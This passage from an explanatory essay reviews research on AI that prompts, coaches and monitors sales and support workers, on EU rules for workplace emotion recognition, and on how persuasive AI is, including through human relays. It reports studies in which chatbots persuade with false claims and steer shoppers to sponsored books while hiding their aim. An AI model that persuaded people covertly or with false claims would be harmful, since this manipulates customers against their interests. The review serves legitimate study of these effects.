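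Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat this as learning, which is probably good for technical support. But it also makes adherence an incomplete measure of steering, because workers who have absorbed habits from the software will use them even in chats where it suggests nothing, and the log will show no suggestion being followed. If they had learned a sales technique from the software, they would still have had it after the software was switched off.

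The text of the chats is consistent with this. With the assistant, lower-skilled workers began to write more like higher-skilled ones, and workers' English became more fluent, especially outside the United States. The researchers call the evidence on convergence suggestive. One would expect convergence from a model that the vendor had trained to favour top performers' chats.

Customers' messages also became more polite, and customers were less likely to ask for a supervisor. Fewer workers left the job, mainly because more of the newer ones stayed. The suggested wording seems to have reduced the number of insults, whereas the script Leidner's counter workers used gave them some protection by letting them take insults less personally.

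This evidence all comes from support work. Customers wanted their software to work, and workers earned more by fixing it, so a suggestion that helped one usually helped the other. In a sales call, their interests may conflict, because the customer may be best off buying nothing. Workers in the study followed many suggestions, and increasingly so, but those suggestions mostly served the customer. The study can't show whether workers would follow a pushy sales prompt as readily, or whether customers would stay as satisfied if they did.

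### Coaching salespeople

Experiments with salespeople have mostly tested feedback on past conversations, which workers have time to think about. *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2021) reports three such experiments with financial technology companies, in which an AI coach analysed salespeople's conversations with customers and gave them feedback on how to sell better.

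The first experiment randomly assigned 429 salespeople to the AI coach or to a human manager. Those in the middle of the sales ranking benefited the most from having the AI instead of the human, while those at the bottom and top gained little more from the AI than from the human.

The weakest salespeople got more feedback than they could absorb, according to Luo and colleagues, while the strongest learned less from the AI because they disliked taking its advice. In a second experiment, with 100 low-ranked salespeople, the researchers reduced the feedback and performance improved substantially.

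This seems to contradict Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that the weakest workers gained the most, but the second experiment suggests why both results could be true. The support assistant offered a sentence or two that a struggling worker could use at once, whereas the sales coach produced an analysis that the worker had to understand and then remember on the next call. Live prompts are much easier to follow, so there is good reason to expect novices to rely on them, which may leave novices with less practice in judging prompts for themselves.

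The third experiment tested a fix for the problems at both ends of the ranking. It divided 451 low- and high-ranked salespeople between the AI coach, a human coach, and a combination in which the AI produced the feedback and a human manager delivered it. Both low- and high-ranked salespeople sold more under the combination than under either coach alone, and the low-ranked ones gained more. So the same kind of advice had more effect when a person passed it on. These workers were receiving training, and a customer hearing a sales pitch might react differently.

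A field study published in September 2026 let workers choose whether to look at the feedback. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study*, reports the work of Hisham Abdulhalim and four colleagues at an American software company. Their model used each call's transcript and features such as interruptions and length to estimate how satisfied the customer would be. One group of support workers had the usual coaching. Others could also open a dashboard each day to see their estimated score, and some of these also saw their team's average.

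Offering the dashboard had little effect overall. Workers who chose to open it improved, but by less when it compared them with colleagues. Workers who check their scores voluntarily might have improved anyway, so an employer can't infer from this result what would happen if checking became compulsory.

Another weakness is that the researchers measured improvement by the model's own predicted ratings, so workers might have learned to make calls that the model rated highly without making customers any happier. Three of the researchers were current or former employees of the company. Still, the smaller gain with peer comparison counts against an employer's assumption that more pressure will make feedback work better.

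### When a suggestion becomes an order

Co-op Legal Services, part of the British Co-op group that runs supermarkets and funeral homes, advises people on wills, probate and estates. In October 2026 *The Guardian* reported a whistleblower's account of how the firm uses AI on its calls. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) describes the claims and the firm's reply. A system from OpenAI records and analyses conversations, assesses more than 50 aspects of each one, and gives managers pass and fail scores for analysing workers' performance. The monitoring covers dozens of workers, and some of their callers are recently bereaved. The firm uses the data partly to find ways to raise sales, according to Tech Times UK's account of the same report.

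One worker contrasted this with the old practice of "occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes", and said the new system monitors every word. The firm rejects the whistleblower's description of the system as "oppressive and dystopian", and says nobody has made a formal complaint. It says reviewing every conversation helps it keep standards high, support its staff and meet its regulator's requirements. Those are real benefits if the scoring is sound, since a grieving caller who gets wrong advice about probate may not find out for months.

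A worker who knows the criteria can treat them as instructions for the next call. Suppose one of the 50 criteria were "mentioned our will-writing service". A worker talking to someone whose husband died last week might decide to bring it up another day. The software would record a fail, and although a sensible manager would read the transcript and agree with the worker, a busy one might see only that the worker's pass rate had dropped.

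The effect of that fail depends on what the employer does with it. Neither Rose nor Tech Times UK describes any effect of the Co-op scores on pay or discipline. Union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that, in call centres, measures related to sentiment can change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. For a £250 monthly bonus, that would be a change of up to £100.

Workers also told Pannini and Benassi that their scores had fallen without explanation after the software was introduced. Managers and outside developers usually assured workers that it analysed only the technical content of a call. Many of the representatives, who came from eight call centres, doubted this, and many suspected that the software might penalise some accents or disadvantage neurodiverse workers. Pannini and Benassi didn't test the software, so these remain suspicions. But a worker who can't tell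 what lowers the score has a reason to be cautious about everything, and so to follow even prompts that could safely be ignored.

#### A target for adherence

Suppose an employer pays a monthly bonus to workers who follow at least 90% of the software's live prompts. A worker who receives 400 prompts a month can refuse 40 and still get the bonus. If 60 of the prompts are wrong for the customer at hand, even a conscientious worker who spots all 60 must relay 20 of them or lose the bonus.

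The worker can at least use the 40 refusals on the worst prompts. But accidents will use up some of them, such as when a caller hangs up before the worker can say the line. If there are 25 accidents, the worker has 15 refusals left and must relay 45 of the 60 bad prompts. At a target of 95%, the worker would lose the bonus through accidents alone. The employer never ordered anyone to give bad advice, and the screen may still show a note telling workers to use their own judgement.

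The employer could avoid much of this by letting workers mark prompts as unsuitable, excluding those prompts from the calculation, and checking a sample of them for abuse. Airbnb's support workers already gave reasons when they rejected suggested replies, though the company collected these reasons to retrain its models. Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about sentiment analysis where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Workers can easily ask for a review in some call centres but struggle to get one in others, and many managers have a limited understanding of how the software reaches its scores.

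Employers also tend to consult workers late. In many cases Pannini and Benassi studied, workers' representatives heard about the software only after the company had decided to adopt it, so they had little say over how it would affect pay or discipline.

### What European law forbids and requires

The European Union's AI Act bans most software that infers workers' emotions, and it will impose duties on employers who use AI to manage people.

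The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers AI that infers a person's emotions at work from biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as the face or voice. It has exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, lists call centres' use of webcams and voice recognition to track employees' anger among its *Prohibited practices*.

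The ban is narrow, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, which draws on the law and the European Commission's guidelines. It doesn't cover inferring emotion from written text, or detecting a raised voice, unless the software uses the raised voice to infer an emotion. A cue to slow down is therefore probably lawful, but telling a worker "you sound irritated" based on their voice probably isn't. A system that rates the worker's words as irritated from a transcript seems to escape the ban, even though the worker might not notice any difference.

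The guidelines may also allow employers to use emotion recognition for training. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), which uses sales calls as a case study, interprets them as allowing this if the results don't reach the personnel department or affect assessment, promotion or the working relationship. It notes that the Act contains no such exception, so an employer who relies on it takes a risk. If the exception is valid, the same emotional score could be lawful as private feedback but become unlawful if it affected a bonus.

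In 2022, before the Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in its voice recordings. It stressed that employees are vulnerable because they are subordinate to their employer.

The Act treats AI for managing workers as "high-risk", which brings extra obligations but not a ban. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them, and the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) now gives 2 December 2027. Employers will then have to keep the system's logs for at least six months and monitor its performance, as *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* explains. The Act will also require human oversight, and under Recital 92, part of its preamble, employers should inform workers and their representatives before introducing such a system.

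Whether a coaching tool counts as high-risk will depend largely on what the employer does with its output. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples. A scheduling system that ranks workers by measures such as customer ratings, and so affects their shifts and variable pay, is high-risk, but a system that gives workers private feedback on voluntary training is not. By that reasoning, software that only suggests replies might not be high-risk, but it probably would be if the employer evaluated workers by how closely they followed the suggestions.

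Britain has no equivalent law, so the workers at Co-op Legal Services and in Pannini and Benassi's survey can't rely on these rules. The Act also doesn't stop employers in the EU from telling workers to read out a sales line, as employers did with printed scripts. The ban on inferring emotions covers workers but not customers, so a call centre may still use voice recognition to track callers' emotions, as the law firm CMS notes in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. Software may therefore tell a worker that the customer sounds anxious and suggest what to say next.

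## Does an AI's persuasive power survive being passed on by a human?

AI systems can now persuade people better than expert humans can, at least in typed conversations. But when an AI drafts a reassuring reply for an anxious customer, the customer hears it only if the worker says it. The worker might make the reply less persuasive by shortening or softening it, or more persuasive by sounding like someone who cares.

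The most direct test would randomly assign customers to an AI, a worker without AI help, or a similar worker who gets live prompts from the same AI. Researchers have tested parts of this design, but they don't seem to have compared all three in real sales conversations.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well AI persuades people directly, from four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

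Ordinary people from an online panel moved opinions by 4.7 points compared with the control group. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved them by 6.9 points, and elite debaters, including world championship competitors, moved them by 8.3. The AI systems averaged 13.9 points, and no individual human persuader beat them. The debaters had researched their issues in advance, practised for about an hour and a half, and could win bonuses of £1,000.

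The fourth experiment came closer to selling. After a chat about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers whose firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years. But the canvassers had to type, which may not be how they persuade best.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. Fading matters less in sales, since a customer can sign a two-year contract before the effect fades.

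### Why the AI did better

The AI systems' messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. The models didn't keep to a word limit reliably, so the researchers adjusted each model's target every day. For example, if a model had averaged 55 words halfway through the experiment against a goal of 51, its target for the second half would be 47.

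| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 9.7 points |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | About 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | 294 | Under 1 second | 13.9 points |

The slowed AI only tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points. Between sessions, those debaters had used a tool to practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that this coaching raised the debaters' effect by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. (This estimate differs from the 1.4-point gap between 9.7 and 8.3 because the two sets of conversations come from different studies.) Seeing the AI's answers afterwards didn't help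 the debaters write faster.

Hackenburg and colleagues think volume mattered because longer messages carried more information. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without limits and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

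This explanation fits the evidence well, but the experiment changed message length and speed together and didn't vary the number of claims separately. The slowed AI also scored about 7 points lower out of 100 on making people feel understood, though its scores for strong arguments and for teaching people something fell more, by about 12 points.

The accuracy of the claims seems to have mattered less than their quantity. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. If the same is true on sales calls, a worker who notices a false claim in a live prompt and replaces it with a true one may lose little persuasiveness.

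*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) suggests a different explanation: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024, was more persuasive than paid human persuaders because it expressed more conviction. Both tried to steer quiz takers towards particular answers, some right and some wrong. Quiz takers chose the answer that the AI argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. The gap was wider when the answer was wrong (45.7% compared with 35.4%). The researchers inferred the role of conviction from an analysis of the messages.

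Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same pattern and didn't find it. Their AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and controlling for such wording didn't shrink the AI's advantage. The disagreement matters for steering because a worker can pass on confident wording by reading it aloud, but few callers would listen to dozens of facts.

Liu and colleagues also found that the AI's influence weakened over the quiz's ten questions, while the human persuaders' influence didn't. Quiz takers paired with the AI may have learned that their partner was sometimes wrong. A customer who speaks to a different worker on each call would find it harder to learn that the software prompting all of those workers is sometimes wrong.

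### How much a worker can relay

None of the human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had live help from an AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. Their results therefore don't measure the effect of live AI prompts, and any conclusion about prompted workers drawn from them is an inference.

The slowed AI is probably a better guide than the unlimited one to how persuasive a prompted worker would be, because live prompts are short. Salesforce's demonstration system, for example, produces answers of two to four sentences. A worker relaying answers that short would say much less than the unlimited AI, but the slowed AI still moved opinions about twice as far as ordinary people did (9.7 points compared with 4.7). Good prompts might therefore increase an ordinary worker's effect by as much as 5 points, and an expert's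 by much less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern among support workers, with the least skilled gaining the most.

But those workers followed only 38% of the suggestions. If following 38% of the suggestions brought 38% of the possible gain, an ordinary worker would reach about 6.6 points, close to the professional canvassers' 6.9. The gain is unlikely to be proportional, though, because one well-timed suggestion could matter more than ten others.

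The medium could also change the estimate. In a text chat, a worker may be able to send a long suggestion with one click. The customer would then receive nearly everything the AI wrote, delayed only by the time it takes the worker to read it, if the worker reads it at all.

People speak at roughly 150 words a minute on the phone, so a worker could say nearly 240 words in the 95 seconds a debater took to produce 54. Part of the debaters' disadvantage therefore came from typing. But a customer on the phone can interrupt and can't scroll back, so they may not take in that much.

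### When a person speaks a machine's words

Having a human relay an AI's words also affects who the customer thinks is talking. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram began studying a similar arrangement, in which a person wore a hidden earpiece and repeated, word for word, what somebody in another room was saying. Milgram called the combination a cyranoid, after the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano woos Roxane by supplying the words for a more handsome man. *The Body That Speaks* (Gillespie and Corti, 2016) reports that, with practice, a person can repeat speech about a quarter of a second behind the source.

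Milgram once supplied the words for 11- and 12-year-old children while teachers interviewed them. None of the teachers appeared to sense that the child was repeating someone else's words.

In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) replaced the hidden human with a chatbot and called the result an echoborg. In their third experiment, 41 people expected a ten-minute chat with another participant. They spoke aloud, and a researcher in the next room typed their words into a chatbot. For 21 of them, the chatbot's answers appeared on a screen. The other 20 sat opposite a woman who repeated the answers she heard through an earpiece.

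Afterwards, 14 of the 21 people who had read the answers said they felt they had been talking to a computer or robot, compared with 3 of the 20 who had met the woman.

People who met the woman rated their comfort at 3.44 out of 10, compared with 5.52 for those who read text, and they didn't find their partner any more human-like. They noticed that something was wrong, but most of them attributed it to her, and 15 of the 20 suspected that she was acting or giving scripted answers.

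Corti and Gillespie also tested people who knew that a chatbot might be involved. In one experiment, they told participants that their partner was either passing on a chatbot's words or only pretending to be a chatbot. Of the 28 who met a person, 22 thought she was pretending, compared with 11 of the 30 who read text. In another experiment, participants questioned a chatbot and a human and had to say which was which. Having human speakers voice both sets of answers did little to disguise the chatbot, which was a poor one, and 18 of 20 participants still identified the human correctly, as did all 21 who read text.

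The groups were tiny, and the chatbots (Cleverbot, Mitsuku and Rose) were primitive by current standards. They often failed to follow the conversation, and in the third experiment their replies took about four to six seconds on average. People would have far fewer reasons to be suspicious of a current model or uncomfortable with it.

Customers also expect some scripting from a call centre. If a worker's sentence sounds slightly stilted, a customer may assume the worker is reading from a script and not suspect that software wrote the line seconds earlier. The experiments measured what people noticed, not whether they were persuaded. They support the idea that a human speaker can hide an AI's role, but they don't show whether the AI's words become more convincing when a human says them.

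### Live suggestions during a conversation

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing a relay in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*. They paired 1,574 people in the United States who disagreed about gun laws and had them chat by text. In some pairs, one person received help from GPT-3. At every second turn, it offered three rewordings of that person's message before it was sent. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and the third was simply more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit them or keep the original.

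Writers accepted two-thirds of the suggestions, a much higher share than in the support study. This may be because the software reworded what they already wanted to say, whereas a sales prompt often introduces something new.

The AI's change of tone affected the other person in the conversation. People whose partners had the assistant rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on measures such as feeling heard and understood. They also became about 2.5 points more willing to respect their political opponents' views, or about 6 points in conversations that ran to full length. The partners who had the assistant didn't rate the conversation any higher. The researchers found no sign of these effects when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

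The assistant didn't change views on gun laws any more than an ordinary conversation did. But Argyle and colleagues had designed it to preserve the writer's position, so the result doesn't rule out an AI persuading people through a human. The study also shows that software can make one person seem more understanding to another, which is what a cue to show empathy is meant to do on a sales call.

Feeling understood might not increase sales by much. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, most of the human persuaders' conversations relied less on facts than on stories, on open questions and listening, or on the other person's values. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. But a customer who feels understood may stay on the line longer and so hear more offers.

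#### Advice compared with direct action

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested one AI both as a source of advice and as a stand-in for the player. In groups of three, 243 people played games trading coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. In one game, an AI adviser suggested what to do. In another, an AI coach commented on the player's own plan, and in the third, players could let the AI take their turn. Using the AI was always optional, and the other players couldn't see who had used it.

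In an earlier experiment with the same game, groups without AI achieved an average of 0.537 of the largest possible gain. Access to an AI that could act for players raised this share by 0.084, although the evidence is only suggestive after adjusting for the number of comparisons. The adviser raised it by 0.006 and the coach by 0.026, and either result could easily be due to chance. Players still preferred the adviser, which 44% chose for future games, compared with 19% for the AI that could act for them.

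Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players changed, overrode or ignored the AI's suggestions, and so drifted back to the cautious trades that people make without help. Call-centre workers who leave out or soften the AI's live prompts would have a similar effect.

Judging by individual trades, the filter seems to have been weaker than this. When a player used the adviser and another player accepted the resulting offer, the trade created 3.20 units of value for the two of them, compared with 3.29 when the AI acted alone. The number of such trades was also nearly the same, at 158 and 160. So the advice seems to have lost little of its value when players used it.

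The difference was larger for offers that players made without AI, which created 3.11 units per accepted trade in games where the AI could act for players and 2.68 in games with the adviser. Zhu and colleagues believe that the AI's good offers improved the trades available to everyone. The comparison covers only accepted trades, so it can't measure how many good suggestions players discarded.

Players with the adviser also had only 60 seconds to make an offer, and the AI took about 10 of them to respond. Workers on a live call face similar time pressure, but their employer may record which prompts they skip, whereas the players had no supervisor. The game also rewarded trades that helped both sides, so the advice was often good for the person receiving the offer, while a sales prompt may not be good for the customer.

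People can also learn from an AI's advice between conversations. The negotiation coach in *ACE* (Shea, Kallala and colleagues, 2024) looks for mistakes in a practice negotiation and gives feedback before the next one. Users improved more than people who got no feedback or a different kind of feedback. The elite debaters may have gained less from coaching because they made fewer mistakes that a coach could correct.

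### AI that sells without a worker

If a human relay passes on only part of an AI's persuasive power, the effect on customers depends on how persuasive the AI is in sales to begin with. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

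| How people shopped | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

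Most of the increase came from what the chatbot said about the books. Moving from a search engine to a chatbot that put sponsored books at the top of its list raised the share by only 4.4 percentage points, which could be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised it by another 34 points. Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, their quality can't explain the increase.

This suggests that an AI may influence customers more by drafting an argument for the worker than by only naming a product to recommend. A worker who sees only a product name has to make the case for it, and may not make a strong one.

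The chatbot's persuasive effect fell by about 20 percentage points when it had to hide its aim. When a worker relays the pitch, the software is hidden from the customer but doesn't have to tone the pitch down. However, the customer still knows that a salesperson wants to sell, whereas only 22% of people in the experiment reported noticing any bias even when the chatbot persuaded openly.

After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1. About a third kept the book, and the differences between the versions could be due to chance. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each version with a chatbot that tried to persuade, compared with about 1 point for the search engine. Participants had little at stake in choosing a free book, so these results may not apply to buying insurance or a phone contract.

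#### AI against sales staff

Tannenbaum's trial compared the sales chatbot Javo with professional salespeople, the 59 live-chat staff of 20 websites. Each visitor was randomly offered one or the other, and Javo introduced itself as an AI. Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26% of those who talked to Javo went on to buy, book or become a qualified sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to staff. Customer satisfaction was almost identical. A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with staff.

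Humans did much better here than in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The staff knew their products, and their customers had come to the site with some interest in buying. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that experienced salespeople might do better than the persuaders they tested. Knowing that Javo was an AI may also have put some customers off.

Visitors could see whether they were getting a person or an AI before they wrote anything, so the two kinds of chat may have attracted different people. Tannenbaum, whose company sells Javo, reports no advance registration or independent statistical review. The paper's plan also allows Javo to fall up to 10% short of the staff and still count as their equal, while its results use a limit of 7%, though Javo met both.

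The transcripts suggest that live prompts might help staff propose a concrete next step, such as a booking. Staff did this in only 78% of conversations, compared with 88% for Javo, and software could easily prompt them to do it. They were about as likely as Javo to ask about the customer's needs before recommending anything (81% and 82% of conversations). The trial didn't include a group of staff with prompts from Javo, so it can't show whether prompts would have increased their sales.

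Tannenbaum also cites a field experiment on loan renewals that Luo and colleagues published in 2019, two years before their sales-coach trials. When customers didn't know they were dealing with a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Customers of a prompted worker don't know about the software either, so this is another reason to expect novices to gain the most from live prompts. But the chatbot dealt with customers directly, while a prompted novice might read a good line too late or sound nervous.

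## Do customers gain or lose when AI guides the seller?

If live prompts help a worker sell more phone contracts, the extra buyers may have found a contract that suits them, or they may be paying for something they don't need. Sales figures, such as Verizon's reported rise in sales, don't show which. To find out, researchers have to examine what customers bought and what happened to them afterwards. Some of the most useful studies come from insurance, where researchers can often calculate how much a bad choice costs the customer.

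Human sellers gave customers bad advice long before AI, so it is fair to compare AI-guided sellers' advice with that rather than with an ideal adviser's.

### Mis-selling without AI

*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) reports how life insurance agents in India advised trained shoppers. The figures below come from a 2013 draft of the paper.

Term insurance is cheap because it pays out only if the customer dies while the policy is running. Whole-life and endowment policies combine cover with saving and cost far more. In pilot visits, the shoppers said they wanted cover against risk and preferred to save in a bank. Term insurance was the right product for them, but Anagol and colleagues found that agents recommended it in only 9% of those visits.

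The mistake was expensive. A 35-year-old man could buy an endowment policy from India's largest insurer for 25,186 rupees a year (about $500), payable for 16 years. Or he could buy a 25-year term policy for 2,767 rupees a year and put the difference into government savings certificates that paid 8%. With the second option, his family would get more if he died at any point in the 25 years, and he would have about 50% more money at the end if he survived.

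The agent, however, had a financial incentive to sell the endowment policy. At one bank that sold MetLife's policies, first-year commission was capped at 35% for whole-life plans and 25% for term plans. At those rates, the agent would earn about 8,800 rupees in the first year from the endowment policy above and about 700 from the term policy.

Commission is not the only reason agents give bad advice. A later experiment varied both what shoppers needed and which product they said they preferred. Agents responded as much to a mistaken preference as to a real need, even when the suitable product paid the higher commission. Telling customers they are wrong can lose the sale. Agents' limited knowledge of the products also accounts for part of the bad advice, according to a follow-up survey in the 2017 article, so some agents may have believed what they were saying.

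Shoppers who mentioned having already talked to another agent got better advice, and those who seemed to know little about insurance got worse advice. From July 2010, India's insurance regulator made agents disclose their commission on one type of policy, which was linked to the stock market. Agents became much less likely to recommend it, and instead recommended whole-life policies, which paid a higher commission that was still hidden.

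These agents didn't need a script, but ACE Cash Express, an American payday lender, put some of its pressure on borrowers in writing. Its loans fell due after about two weeks, and borrowers who couldn't repay often paid new fees to extend them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, describes in its *Consent Order* (2014) how ACE used training manuals to instruct debt collectors to "create a sense of urgency". One manual also showed "The Loan Process" as a circle in which a borrower runs out of cash and doesn't pay, the account goes to collections, and the borrower applies for another loan.

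Some collectors went well beyond the manuals. They told borrowers that outside debt collectors would charge them fees and report them to credit bureaus, although ACE's contracts with those firms prohibited both. Some threatened lawsuits or criminal prosecution, which ACE didn't pursue over unpaid loans. One told borrowers that a nonexistent "FDCPA Department" (named after the law on debt collection) wouldn't let ACE delay passing on their debts. When overdue borrowers said they couldn't afford a new loan, collectors cited ACE's approval of the old one as evidence that they could.

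ACE neither admitted nor denied the findings. It had to provide $5 million in refunds and pay a $5 million penalty, according to the CFPB's *ACE Cash Express, Inc*. The order also required the company to record its collection calls and monitor them regularly. Software that reviews every call would be good at detecting claims about an invented legal department, if the employer set it up to look for them.

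The American bank Wells Fargo harmed customers mainly through its sales targets. It rewarded branch staff for selling each customer more products, and some met their targets by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties to the CFPB and other authorities. Its own review had identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts that customers might not have authorised. About 85,000 of those had incurred fees, totalling roughly $2 million. A better script wouldn't have protected these customers, because many of them never heard a sales pitch.

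An employer could put ACE's written instruction into a live prompt, and a model trained on successful calls could learn the threats that ACE never wrote down. The influence of targets and commissions is harder to see in the software. Even a tool that never suggests a false claim can help workers make more of the sales their pay already rewards.

### A score for who wants to buy

*Artificial Intelligence and Customer Acquisition in Retail Financial Services* (Xing Liu, 2024) analyses an experiment on a tool of this kind. A large Chinese insurance agency ran the experiment from August to November 2021, independently of Liu's research.

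The agency's agents share articles and advertisements on WeChat, China's largest social network. When someone opens one, the agent is notified who read it and for how long. An agent with many contacts gets many of these notices and has to guess which readers want insurance. The agency's software uses more than 1,000 features of people's reading to predict how likely each reader is to buy. It labels each reader's intent as high, middle or low and shows the percentage change in their interest over the past week.

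This is lead scoring, and the software doesn't suggest which policy to offer or what to say.

The agency showed the scores to agents whose account numbers ended in an even digit and kept the old screen for the rest. Liu's sample had 11,125 agents, of whom 5,430 could see the scores. Both groups still received the notices about who had read what, so the difference between them reflects the software's analysis of that information rather than access to new information. The software also calculated scores for the other agents' contacts without displaying them, so Liu could compare how the two groups treated people with the same score.

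| Average per agent | Change with the scores |
|---|---|
| Policies sold | +0.31 (11%) |
| Total premiums | +276 yuan (14%) |
| Commission income | +91 yuan (16%) |
| Commission per policy | +69 yuan (22%) |

The agents sold more because they focused on the people most likely to buy. Among contacts whose interest was rising, the gap in sales between high-intent and low-intent people was about twice as wide when agents could see the scores. Less experienced agents and weaker sellers learned the most from the scores, as in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study.

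The scores also changed who bought high-commission policies, which Liu defined as those that paid the agent more than 20% of the premium. High-intent contacts were 0.6 percentage points more likely than low-intent ones to buy such a policy without the scores, and 1.7 points more likely with them. Liu sees this as a sign that agents were choosing customers by both the likelihood of a sale and how much it would pay them.

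A high commission doesn't make a policy bad. Policies that last more than a year made up a slightly larger share of sales for agents with the scores (14.5%, compared with 12.8%). These policies are harder to sell and may be what some families need. The average commission rate didn't change detectably. But the software helped agents judge when to try for a lucrative sale without showing them whether the customer would benefit.

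#### What agents stopped asking

Insurance agents are also supposed to find out about the customer's health and tell the insurer. They earn commission when the customer signs, but get no direct payment for asking good questions about risk. If their customers make too many claims, they can later lose their relationship with an insurer or their place on the platform.

Agents with the scores spent a smaller share of their app use on the pages about health declarations. When they looked at a product's details, they also checked less often whether an insurer would accept the customer.

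The claims fit this pattern. Among high-intent and middle-intent customers of agents with the scores, each 1% of extra cover went with claims that were between 0.15% and 0.5% larger. Liu found no such relationship among customers of the other agents. Economists call this adverse selection, in which people who know they are likely to claim buy more insurance and the insurer knows too little to charge them accordingly.

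The scores didn't predict claims, which suggests that the software didn't cause this by sending agents to people who were already ill. Liu concludes that agents put more effort into closing sales and less into asking about risk. The effect was weaker among agents who worked with only a few insurers and so had more to lose by annoying one. Liu also allows that busy agents may have given customers less help in avoiding losses after the sale.

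The insurer bears this cost first. If it responds by raising prices, healthier customers will pay for it too. Some buyers could also lose more directly. Insurance contracts depend on full disclosure, and Liu notes that customers rely on the agent to guide them through it. A customer whose agent never asked about an old heart condition might learn of the omission only when the insurer disputes a claim. Liu's main measure counts only money that insurers eventually paid, so it would miss that customer.

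### Why few cancellations don't settle the matter

Liu found no sign in the cancellations that agents had sold people the wrong policies. Agents without the scores had 1.6% of their policies cancelled on average, and the rate for agents with the scores was almost the same.

This is mildly reassuring, since customers who felt tricked might have cancelled straight away. However, the margin of error allows for a rise from 1.6% to about 2.2%, an increase of more than a third. Liu also stopped measuring outcomes on 16 November 2021, so even the earliest buyers had only 14 weeks to cancel. Before the experiment, agents' average cancellation rate was about 3%, perhaps partly because their customers had had longer to cancel.

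Most of the policies in the experiment lasted a year or less, so someone who regretted one could let it run out instead of cancelling. Others won't know they have the wrong policy until they make a claim, and the man with the Indian endowment policy might never find out that term insurance would have left him richer.

Cancelling can cost so much that customers are better off keeping a bad product. Under some of the Indian whole-life policies, customers who stopped paying within three years got nothing back. The worst policy to buy may therefore have a low cancellation rate.

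Liu also found that agents with the scores sold a somewhat wider variety of products, which suggests that they searched harder for a good match. But the commission rates on those products varied more too, so the agents may also have been choosing products to raise their own earnings. Judging this would require knowing the best policy for each customer, and Liu does not claim that customers were better or worse off overall.

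### Software built to find a suitable plan

Gruber, Handel and colleagues (2020), in *Managing Intelligence*, had an estimate of the best option for each customer. They studied an American marketplace where older people choose health insurance over the phone with an agent's help. The study covers Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's standard Medicare cover. Customers chose from about 12 plans on average.

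In 2015 the agents had almost no help from software. The average customer ended up with a plan that would cost $1,260 more than the best available one, counting the premium and the medical bills the customer could expect to pay. That was about 30% of total costs.

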